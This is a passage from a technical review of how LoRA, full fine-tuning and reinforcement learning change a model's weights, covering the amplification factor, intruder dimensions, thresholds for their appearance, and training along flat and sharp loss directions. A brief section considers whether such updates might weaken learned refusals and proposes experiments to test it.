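LoRA changes a weight matrix in only a few directions, so it can change each one a lot. If those directions had small singular values before training, LoRA would routinely make weak directions important. Hu and colleagues suggested something similar when they introduced LoRA, and later papers repeat the idea. Research on intruder dimensions suggests instead that training combines many old directions, strong and weak, into a new one.

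### The amplification factor

Hu and colleagues compared a trained update ΔW with the pretrained matrix W. They took the r left and r right singular vectors of ΔW as the columns of two matrices, U and V. The product UᵀWV then describes how W already connected the update's input directions to its output directions. They divided the size of the update by the size of this product:

amplification factor = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖

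Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their example is a query matrix from layer 48 of GPT-3's 96 layers, for which ‖W‖ is 61.95:

| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 6.91 | 3.57 |
| Size of W within the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Size of W within its own leading directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| Size of W within random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
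| Amplification factor | about 21.5 | about 1.9 |

At rank 4, the pretrained weight matrix W was 16 times as strong in the LoRA update's directions as in random ones, so Hu and colleagues concluded that the update amplifies features W already had. But W was far weaker in the update's directions than in its own leading directions, so the update wasn't just repeating W's strongest features. In their account, LoRA amplifies features that matter for the new task and that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized". *Task-Specific Directions* (2024) builds on this account, and *Maintaining Structural Integrity in Parameter Spaces for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes the amplification factor as widely adopted.

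A high factor is weak evidence for amplification, because a random update of the same size would have a factor of about 345. The factor also ignores signs. If W contains 0.3uvᵀ, adding or subtracting 6uvᵀ gives a factor of 20, although subtracting reverses the feature. Hu and colleagues took the lower factor at rank 64 as a sign that only a few directions need amplifying. But the size of W within random directions grows in proportion to r, so the factor's denominator would have grown sixteenfold from rank 4 to rank 64 even for random updates.

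A small ‖UᵀWV‖ also doesn't mean that the directions are weak. If a layer has W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and training makes its second output respond to its first input, the factor is infinite because W has a zero in that position. Yet the update uses the layer's strongest input direction and second-strongest output direction, and adds only a new connection between them.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap more directly in an appendix to the LoRA paper, calculating how much of the squared length of the update's four leading directions lay within the leading tenth of W's directions. The share barely exceeded 0.2, compared with 0.1 for random directions, so if anything this update leaned toward W's strong directions. Hu and colleagues instead took the result as further evidence that the update contains directions W doesn't emphasize. The amount of overlap also depends on the type of matrix. In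 models fine-tuned on math, *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found the most overlap with leading output directions in the value and key matrices, which the GPT-3 example doesn't cover.

### Promoted directions and intruder dimensions

Fine-tuning can give a matrix a new leading direction in two ways, one of which is to amplify an existing weak direction. For example, adding 12 to the smallest singular value of diag(10, 1, 0.1) produces diag(10, 1, 12.1). The weakest direction becomes the strongest, but the three singular vectors don't change.

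The update could instead point along an equal mix of 100 old directions. Its cosine similarity with each would be 1/√100, or 0.1, so it would closely match none of them. If the update is strong enough, this mix becomes a leading singular vector of the new matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) calls such vectors intruder dimensions.

To find intruder dimensions, Shuttleworth and colleagues compute the singular vectors of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compare each of the ten leading new vectors with every old one, and count it as an intruder if its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold such as 0.5. At that threshold, each old direction accounts for less than a quarter of an intruder's squared length. An equal mix of five old directions therefore counts as an intruder, whether those directions were strong or weak. A weak old direction that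 fine-tuning only strengthens doesn't count, because it still closely matches an old vector.

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, define the term differently. They first find the smallest set of leading components that holds a chosen share of the matrix's squared singular values. An intruder, for them, is a direction in the fine-tuned matrix that lies almost entirely outside the space those components span. The two definitions often disagree:

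| New leading direction | Intruder by cosine | Intruder by subspace |
|---|---|---|
| One old minor direction | No | Yes |
| Equal mix of five old leading directions | Yes | No |
| Equal mix of five old minor directions | Yes | Yes |
| Equal mix of all old directions | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the spectra of real models. In the three models that Wang, Gu and Huang examined, the leading two thirds of the components accounted for more than 99% of the sum of squared singular values. An equal mix of all directions would have about two thirds of its squared length in the space spanned by those leading components, which is far too much for the mix to count as an intruder by Wang, Gu and Huang's definition.

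They object to the cosine test because reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines without changing what the network computes. This is true, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder units. Their own definition has the same weakness. If a layer's leading space consists only of its first output, swapping the first two outputs moves the leading direction completely outside that space, even if the next layer compensates for the swap.

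The distinction matters for methods meant to prevent forgetting by protecting the leading components. *OPLoRA* (2025) projects LoRA's update so that the k largest singular values and their vectors stay unchanged. With k = 1, it would still allow the change from diag(10, 1, 0.1) to diag(10, 1, 12.1). In a larger matrix, it would also allow a strong new component that mixes all the unprotected directions.

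### Scaling intruders down

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders in LLaMA models fine-tuned on instructions, math and code, and in the smaller RoBERTa fine-tuned on six classification tasks. LoRA produced them in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning and, on math, LoRA at rank 2,048 produced almost none among the ten leading singular vectors. When they followed an intruder through training, its singular value grew gradually while its direction kept changing.

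Part of the cause may be that low-rank fine-tuning multiplies two trained matrices, B and A. If each stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and these directions line up, their product stretches them by 9 and 1. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of leading intruder dimensions fell sharply.

In RoBERTa, models with more intruders also had a higher loss on pretraining text, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across learning rates and training epochs. A higher learning rate could cause both, so they also changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had an intruder, they multiplied the singular value of the largest one by λ:

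W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

With λ = 1 nothing changes, and with λ = 0 the component disappears. In this table, forgetting means the rise in loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning had caused:

| Model and task | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.1 | −3.3% | −52.0% |
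| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2, math | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2, math | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Slightly shrinking the intruder dimensions removed a good deal of forgetting and did little harm to the new skill. Shrinking them more could damage the skill badly, especially at low ranks, so the skill depended on these dimensions even if they were larger than necessary.

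As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a neighboring pretrained component of similar size, and forgetting rose. But weakening a pretrained component removes part of the original model, whereas weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. Shrinking the whole update would be a better control, because under the quadratic approximation, multiplying every part of an update by 0.7 would cut the added loss by 51%, whether or not the update contained intruders. The experiment shows that intruders account for much of the forgetting, but not that a component does extra damage because it is an intruder.

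Forgetting doesn't require intruders either. After a single task, full fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA, although it produced almost no intruders. But when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, LoRA caused faster forgetting of earlier tasks, especially at low ranks, and its intruders accumulated from one task to the next.

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, give another reason for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of math, translation and instructions in Hausa, and added a loss term that favored spreading the LoRA update more evenly over the available directions. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to 14.65 and slightly improved the fit to the training data. Yet the share of singular-value mass on directions with no strong pretrained counterpart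 barely changed, at 0.97 with the extra term and 0.96 without it. Fully training the same matrices also put most of the mass on such directions. This share is a different measure from a count of such directions among the ten leading vectors, but the results suggest that forgetting depends more on how concentrated the update is than on whether its directions are new.

Wang, Gu and Huang tested the role of minor output directions by projecting LoRA updates back into the leading space of the pretrained weights. This often restored some of the performance the models had lost on other tasks. Projection also makes the update smaller, so the result has the same ambiguity as the scaling experiment. Their theory doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because in their linear model with squared error, a given change in the output does equal damage inside and outside the leading space.

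### The critical strength

Suppose one component of an update to a weight matrix W is θuvᵀ, where u and v have length one and θ is the component's strength. The component blends into W's existing singular vectors when θ is small, but stands out as a new one, called an intruder, when θ is large. Shuttleworth and colleagues observe that a random direction should produce an intruder once θ exceeds W's largest singular value, σ₁. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates a more exact threshold for each matrix.

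They start from an equation with no approximations. A number z above σ₁ is a singular value of W + θuvᵀ when

(X − 1/θ)² = ΦᵤΦᵥ

For a square matrix, the terms are

Φᵤ = Σ (u·uᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Φᵥ = Σ (v·vᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²)

X = Σ (u·uᵢ)(v·vᵢ) σᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²)

Φᵤ and Φᵥ depend on how much of the update lies along each old direction, while X depends on whether the update pairs inputs with outputs the way W does.

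Xie and Alanwar then assume that u and v point in random directions relative to W. In n dimensions, each squared overlap is then about 1/n, and the terms of X tend to cancel because their signs are random. The equation for a square matrix becomes

1/θ = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

The right-hand side falls as z rises above σ₁, so the equation has no solution there for a weak component. Setting z just above σ₁ gives θ̄, the smallest θ with a solution. For a large square random matrix whose largest singular value is 2, θ̄ is 1, half of what the simpler rule gives.

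LoRA multiplies BA by a fixed factor γ before adding it to W. To vary the strength, Xie and Alanwar multiply the whole update by a further factor s, so that s = 1 is the model as trained. If σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, the critical strength is

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Developers can calculate θ̄ before training because it depends only on W, but s* also requires the trained update or an estimate of its size.

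The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires choosing a z slightly larger than σ₁, where the sum becomes infinite. Moving z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changes θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the typical layer of five of their models, and by more in two others. These changes exceed the factor of two that they allow for a successful prediction. They fixed the choice before running the tests, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results.

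### Testing the threshold

Xie and Alanwar's main test used 18 LoRA adapters (trained updates) on seven models, most of them trained on math. The models included ordinary language models and Mamba, which has no attention layers. For each adapted matrix, the researchers tried 25 values of s over a hundredfold range and recorded the first at which an intruder appeared among the ten leading vectors. This observed threshold was within a factor of two of s* in 82% of the 9,840 scans.

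The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because giving every layer the median observed threshold of its adapter reaches 83%, though this requires running the scans first. The simpler rule based on σ₁ reaches 71% but ranks the layers slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.66. Xie and Alanwar regard the 82% as their weakest evidence and point instead to how well the formula separates layers with intruders from layers without them at s = 1. It scores 0.89 on that test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

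The original formula does poorly on matrices with a few isolated large singular values, so the researchers averaged its prediction with one that ignores those values. This raised accuracy to 98%. They chose the combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, so their strongest result is the 99.7% accuracy it then reached on six published adapters that other people had trained.

Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates of equal size for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. A single random direction created intruders in every matrix, typically at s = 0.50, as predicted. A direction aligned with one of the matrix's less prominent components also produced a new leading singular value at about s = 0.50, but it never counted as an intruder because the matrix already contained that direction. This is the same distinction as in the diag(10, 1, 0.1) example. Spreading the update over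 16 random directions delayed intruders by a factor of three. They used these updates to study how intruders form and did not measure how much forgetting each one causes. That measurement would show whether promoting an old minor component is safer than creating an intruder of the same strength.

They attribute the lack of intruders after full fine-tuning to its update being spread over many directions, about 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The update's largest singular value was only 0.005 to 0.008 of the threshold. However, spreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By their measure of spread, the largest singular value of an update over 385 directions must be at least 1/√385, or about a twentieth, of the update's total size. If that value is 0.005 of the threshold, the entire update is at most a tenth of the threshold and would create no intruder even if it all pointed in one direction.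 Their figure leaves out movement within the leading pretrained directions, so the true total may be larger. Still, the updates from full fine-tuning seem to have been small as well as spread out.

### Forgetting near the threshold

Xie and Alanwar next measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as they increased the strength of each adapter:

| Adapter | Median observed threshold | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
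|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, math, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | not given |
| Mamba, math, rank 256 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Llama, math, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

In 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value at a strength between 0.8 and 2.3 times the median threshold. This strength and the median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86. In a second batch with more models and settings, the range widened to 0.28–2.97 times the threshold, so forgetting sometimes began well before most layers had intruders.

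Some of the correlation is an artifact of differences in adapter size. If one adapter is exactly twice as large as another, it reaches both its intruder threshold and any given level of damage at half the value of s. These two values of s would therefore be correlated across adapters of different sizes even if intruders did no harm.

In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar strengthened either only the layers above their predicted thresholds or only those below, and matched the total size of the added update. In Mistral at s = 2, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the layers above threshold and to 39 with the others. The loss rose by about 7.6 and 2.1 respectively, a ratio of 3.6. The 240-fold difference they describe is much larger because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In Qwen and Llama, the damage to perplexity differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Strengthening the layers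 above threshold therefore does more damage for the same size of update, but any large change to those layers might be harmful. Comparing an intruder with a promoted component in the same layer would test whether the difference comes from the layers themselves.

Xie and Alanwar also turned the threshold into a training rule that limits LoRA's scaling factor in each layer so that the largest component should end at 0.7θ̄. For the Mistral adapter, where 91% of layers had intruders, the rule reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on the math task.

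Setting the scaling factor separately for each layer contributed little to this improvement, since reducing it uniformly to the same average strength worked about as well, within the noise. Halving the learning rate did even better on perplexity, which rose by only 1.12, and kept math accuracy at a similar level. The rule is therefore useful mainly for estimating how strong an update a model can tolerate, although it needs one earlier training run for calibration. It correctly left Qwen almost unchanged, since that adapter was already far below the threshold.

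### What intruders are made of

Intruders in real adapters appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted. Xie and Alanwar call this an anti-alignment bias and traced it to two main causes. Across their scans, the median ratio of observed to predicted threshold was 0.80. Replacing the assumption of random directions with the measured overlaps between the update's largest component and W's singular vectors raised the ratio to 0.90. Considering all the update's components, any of which might cross the threshold first, raised it to 0.95. So the position of trained updates relative to the pretrained directions accounts for about half of the gap between the observed and predicted thresholds.

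This correction implies that the updates lean toward W's leading directions. In Φᵤ and Φᵥ, the weight z/(z² − σᵢ²) is larger for directions with larger singular values, so the measured overlaps can lower the predicted threshold only if the update lies, on balance, more along the leading directions than a random update would. That agrees with the overlap in GPT-3, which was about twice the random level.

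It also gives an indirect estimate of how much of an intruder lies among minor components. In a square matrix, a random direction has about half its squared length along the weaker half of the singular vectors and a tenth along the weakest tenth. If trained updates lean toward strong directions, their shares along the weak ones should be somewhat lower. The intruder leans further toward strong directions, because an old direction's contribution to the new singular vector is roughly inversely proportional to z² − σᵢ². If z is 10, the divisor is 19 for an old direction with a singular value of 9 and 99 for one with a singular value of 1. Xie and Alanwar's method yields an intruder's overlap with every old singular vector, so adding up the squared overlaps with the minor ones would measure their share directly.

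LoRA can still amplify a layer's response to a weak direction without targeting that direction. Suppose an intruder has a singular value of 12 and responds to an equal mix of 100 old input directions, each with weight 0.1. One of those directions had a singular value of only 0.1 in W, so an input of length 1 along it used to produce an output of length 0.1. The intruder now adds 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 along its own output direction. The layer's response to this input is about twelve times as large as before, and the original singular value no longer describes it, even though the old direction hasn't become a leading singular vector.

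### Refusals under LoRA

Shuttleworth et al. and Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting mainly as loss on ordinary text and accuracy on common-sense tests, which contain few harmful requests, so their results are poor evidence of whether this process weakens refusals. A model could stop refusing harmful requests with hardly any change in perplexity, or become worse at predicting Wikipedia articles and still refuse.

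*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) concerns the reverse process, training reasoning models to be safe. LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with the 16 leading directions of the initial weights than those of full fine-tuning did, which may help explain why LoRA preserved reasoning better. This result does not show whether the refusals learned in safety training would survive further training.

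Springer and colleagues suspected that their Overlap Score missed intruders under LoRA. But although an intruder is a new singular vector, the update that creates it is still a weight direction, and the full Fisher matrix assigns every weight direction a curvature from the start. The estimate of that matrix, based on 100 compressed gradients, may have missed this curvature. The quadratic approximation may also have failed, since LoRA can move the weights a long way along a single direction.

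To test whether intruder dimensions weaken refusals, researchers could scale down the largest ones in a LoRA model that has stopped refusing and see whether the refusals return. As a control, they would need to shrink the whole update in a second copy of the model until both copies had the same loss on the new task. If refusals recovered more in the first copy, the intruder dimensions would be responsible for a disproportionate share of the damage.

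## Whether full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning work through flat directions

The results on LoRA may not apply to full fine-tuning, which follows the gradient wherever it points. Later experiments found that most of the progress in training comes from flat directions. Earlier measurements had suggested that the gradient points mainly along sharp directions, in which case training might leave the flat ones alone and a low curvature score would stay valid.

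### Gradients that point along sharp directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, compared the gradient and Hessian of the training loss in small image classifiers. In a task with k classes, about k eigenvalues of the Hessian are much larger than the rest. Soon after training began, nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay in the space spanned by the k matching eigenvectors. In one network with about 90,000 weights and ten classes, ten directions held almost the whole gradient. The space spanned by those ten directions changed slowly during training, while the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly.

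They inferred that learning may happen mostly within this small space. A step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in ten directions, a step confined to those directions should lower the loss by nearly as much.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by training small networks on images and sentences with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once the sharp directions accounted for more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in three ways: with the full step, with only its sharp component, and with only the remainder. They recomputed the sharp directions at every step.

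When updates kept only the sharp component, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they kept only the remainder, the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training, even though this removed most of each step's length. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for an image classifier and 69% for the sentence model, so the networks still had plenty to learn.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the flat component of each step strongly affected training speed, but rescaling the sharp component barely did.

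### A valley with a sloping floor

The loss in these experiments resembles a steep-sided valley with a floor that slopes gently downhill. From a point slightly up one wall, the steepest way down leads back across the valley, but lower ground lies along the floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two weights:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

Here x runs across the valley and y runs along it. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), and its x component is 99.9% of its length. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125, so setting x to zero would still leave 71% of the loss.

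With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. Without noise, x would nearly vanish within a few dozen steps. But gradients computed on random batches are noisy, and in this model the noise pushes x by 0.01y in a random direction at each step. When y is 0.5, this keeps x at a typical size of about 0.011. The gradient therefore keeps pointing across the valley, and the steps along x mostly undo earlier noise.

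These numbers also show the flaw in the argument for a tiny subspace. Each step along x should lower the loss by about 0.013 according to the first-order estimate, η‖g‖², but overshooting and noise raise it by the same amount on average, so the loss doesn't fall. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for quadratic losses. If the sharp directions are much sharper than the flat ones, there is a range of learning rates at which steps along the sharp directions raise the expected loss and steps along the flat ones lower it.

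Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise by switching to gradients computed on all the training data. The gradient's share in the sharp directions immediately dropped to nearly zero, although separate runs with and without the noise followed almost the same path. Large learning rates can produce the same misleading concentration in the sharp directions without any noise. With learning rate η, a step along a direction of curvature h multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − ηh, so at h = 2/η the weights jump back and forth between the valley walls. Training confined to the sharp directions stalled in this case too.

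The Adam optimizer favors the flat directions even more. Song and colleagues calculated the effective learning rates of the flat and sharp components in a small transformer. Both were 0.01 under plain gradient descent, while under Adam with momentum they averaged 2.66 for the flat component and 0.0004 for the sharp one.

### What the sharp component does

The sharp component still helps keep training stable. When Zakarin and Singh (2025) removed it for longer and at higher learning rates in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, training was faster at first but later became unstable. The largest Hessian eigenvalues, which rose and then leveled off under ordinary SGD, kept rising without the sharp component, including those outside the removed space.

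This is evidence that training changes which directions matter, because movement along flat directions was enough to increase the curvature. Zakarin and Singh recomputed the sharp directions every ten steps, so even a frequently updated projection didn't keep the curvature low. However, they tracked the sizes of the leading eigenvalues, not the curvature along fixed directions, so their results don't show which initially flat directions became sharp.

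In these studies, "flat" loosely means every direction outside the sharpest ten or twenty. Training may need only a few of these flat directions at any given moment. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, ranked Hessian eigenvectors by their share of the gradient instead of by curvature. In small networks that solve differential equations, training in a changing set of top-ranked directions matched full training, provided that they searched for a good step length each time. The flat directions in these studies also form a different space from Belrose and Scherlis's bulk, in which training fails.

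Curvature here means the curvature of the loss being minimized, not of an old behavior as in CurvDelta, so these experiments don't show whether new learning leaves old behaviors unchanged. They do show that moving along a low-curvature direction can greatly change the same loss used to measure the curvature. In the two-weight model, y has a thousandth of the curvature of x but accounts for most of the remaining loss. One small step along y barely changes the loss, but the thousands of steps that training takes in that direction change it a lot.

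### Reinforcement learning and principal weights

The networks discussed so far were all small, and most were trained from scratch. The most detailed claim about flat directions in large language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and the algorithm makes successful answers more likely. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after this training. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.

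Zhu and colleagues explain this with a "three-gate theory":

- **Limited change in outputs:** Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's answer probabilities only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move.
- **Model geometry:** The structure of the pretrained weights steers these small steps away from principal directions and toward directions of low curvature.
- **Numerical precision:** Rounding hides the smallest changes, so a weak preference for some weights looks like a sharp division between changed and unchanged ones.

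Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighboring storable values are about 0.0005 apart near 0.1, but only 0.000008 apart near 0.001. Rounding therefore erases a change of 0.0001 in a weight of 0.1, but not in a weight of 0.001. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

They argue that training still favors certain weights. Five models trained from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one layer that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Training also changed principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank reconstruction of the matrix,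 less often than expected by chance.

Rounding could explain much of this as well. The five runs started with the same small weights, where changes are easiest to see, and the chance level doesn't account for weight size. Principal weights also tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their changes. When Zhu and colleagues left small weights out of the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights fell further, as expected from rounding alone. Comparing updates stored at higher precision would help separate a preference for certain weights from the effect of rounding.

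### Low curvature was inferred

Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, which they considered too computationally demanding to measure in models that write long chains of reasoning. They cited earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights badly damaged reasoning. But a large singular value doesn't imply high curvature, as the layer with weights of 10 and 0.1 showed.

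Their theory doesn't fill this gap. If a step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, its length satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions it uses. With K = 0.0001, the limit is 0.014 if μ is 1 and about 141 if μ is 10⁻⁸. The limit allows longer steps along flat directions, but nothing in it pushes the weights that way. It also undermines the claim that the singular values must stay nearly the same. That claim requires a small update, and the flatter the directions in use, the larger an update the limit permits.

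The rotation test, which Zhu and colleagues call strong causal evidence, has a similar weakness. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, they multiplied one attention matrix by a rotation and adjusted the next to cancel it, so the model computed exactly the same function. They also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the changed weights in these two layers matched those from an unrotated run no better than chance, while the positions in the other layers still matched well.

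However, a rotation doesn't change a matrix's singular values or the Hessian's eigenvalues. It only changes the coordinates, so the same functional change would fall on different entries. The test therefore shows that which entries change depends on the coordinates, which would be true whether or not training preferred flat directions. Rotating the finished update back before comparing it with the original would be more informative.

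### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights while freezing parts of it. Here are its average scores on four math benchmarks:

| Weights open to training | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
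| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal weights gave the worst result, but it scored only about 1.5 points below training the other half. After 500 steps, the recommended combination of non-principal and low-magnitude weights beat a random selection of the same size by 1.5 points. That whole advantage came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and the two averages on the other three benchmarks differed by no more than 0.02 points. The table supports a mild preference for training non-principal weights and shows that reinforcement learning can work without training many of the principal ones.

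Zhu and colleagues also found that PiSSA, which trains principal components, did no better than LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. The collapse may have happened because the training steps were too large for PiSSA, which needed a much lower learning rate than LoRA in Lee and colleagues' supervised experiments.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, accept the off-principal account, but some of their results don't fit it well. They trained two models on math by reinforcement learning and measured how far the singular values had shifted, relative to their original size. GeoRA, their own method, builds a matrix from small and non-principal weights and starts LoRA in its strongest directions. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-8B, then for Llama-3.1-8B:

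| Method | Shift in singular values | Average math score | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 / 0 | 26.5 / 16.5 | 54.3 / 80.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | not given | 33.8 / 24.4 | 50.5 / 75.9 |
| PiSSA | 0.42 / 0.40 | 32.3 / 23.4 | 48.7 / 74.8 |
| LoRA | 0.24 / 0.21 | 31.4 / 21.7 | 52.1 / 77.9 |
| MiLoRA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 31.9 / 22.4 | 51.9 / 78.3 |
| GeoRA | 0.10 / 0.09 | 34.0 / 24.5 | 53.7 / 78.7 |

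PiSSA changed the singular values most, yet it improved math more than LoRA or MiLoRA in both models. Reinforcement learning can evidently work through principal components, although PiSSA also damaged instruction following the most. In a smaller model, GeoRA's average math score was 25.4 with its own starting directions, 24.6 with random ones, and 23.4 with the weakest ones. Choosing directions because they are weak is therefore a poor strategy, even for a method designed to avoid principal ones.

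### How much a random update would change the spectrum

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, qualifies the earlier account. It confirms that reinforcement learning barely changes the singular values, but compares that change with the change a random update would cause.

For a small update ΔW, the singular value σᵢ changes by approximately uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million independent directions, and only the 2,000 of the form uᵢvᵢᵀ change its singular values to first order. A random update would have about 1/2,000 of its squared length along those directions, which is about 2.2% of its length. In one of the follow-up's comparisons, the change in singular values was about 2% of the update's length for reinforcement learning and 32% for supervised fine-tuning.

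After adjusting for matrix shape, the follow-up found that reinforcement learning produced 1.02 to 1.35 times as much spectrum-changing movement as a random update of the same size, depending on the type of matrix. For the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it, the ratio was between 89 and 1,364, and this large difference from a random update needs explaining. Reinforcement learning preserved the spectrum about as well as a random update, so the result is not evidence that it avoids principal directions.

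### Low-rank updates with a long tail

Even if the change to the weights resembles a random update in this respect, its effect on reasoning may not be spread evenly over many directions. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that nearly all the gain in reasoning comes from the largest component of each matrix's update. That component accounts for only a small part of the update's total size, and it has this effect only after being scaled up to match the whole.

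These findings are compatible with small changes in the singular values, because they describe the shape of the update, not how it aligns with the old weights. A single component uvᵀ changes no singular value to first order if it connects an input singular direction of the original matrix to an output singular direction that the matrix paired with a different input.

To test what the rest of the update does, Ye and colleagues also kept only the largest component and scaled it up. Scores on general knowledge and on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, were lower in four of five models. In one model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the SafetyBench score fell from 77.4 to 73.2. They conclude that the smaller components preserve abilities outside math.

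The scaling makes this conclusion doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the likely starting point for that model, scored 78.3 without any of the update's components. The smaller components can't have created an ability that was already there, though they may offset damage from the largest one. Scaling up the largest component may also cause damage. Removing the smaller components without any scaling would help separate these effects.

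### New abilities under an old spectrum

The follow-up's strongest evidence comes from swapping parts of the original and trained weight matrices. In one model, Zhu and colleagues combined the singular vectors from reinforcement learning with the original singular values, and the model kept most of its gains. Combining the new singular values with the original vectors gave no comparable improvement. They also trained Qwen3-4B with its singular values fixed. It took 260 updates to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400, and its final accuracy was 2.2 points higher.

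A small rotation of the singular vectors can greatly change which inputs a weak output direction responds to. Take the layer W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and rotate its first and third output directions by 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) in the plane they span. The singular values are still 10, 1 and 0.1. But the third output, which used to respond only to the third input, with a strength of 0.1, now responds about as strongly to the first. If later layers are sensitive to that output, the model's behavior can change substantially.

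A stable spectrum is therefore no evidence that weak directions have stayed inert, because it describes how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, not which inputs it connects to which outputs. Full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can also change old behavior. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered instruction following by about four points in both models. They don't report how much the singular values shifted in those runs, but the shift was tiny in the runs that the follow-up measured.

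The valley experiments show most clearly that a low curvature-based importance score gives no reason to expect training to leave a direction unchanged. Adam in particular moves fastest along the flat component of the gradient. Whether this harms an old behavior depends on that behavior's own curvature along the path, which none of these studies measured. One could test this for refusals by computing their Fisher matrix before reinforcement learning, then comparing the estimated damage from the actual update with the estimated damage from a random update of the same size.

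## Whether behavior changes anyway after important weights are pruned or frozen

Researchers can also test importance scores by pruning the high-scoring weights (setting them to zero) or freezing them at their current values, and then continuing training. If behavior changes anyway, the change must have come through lower-scoring weights, because only those could be updated.

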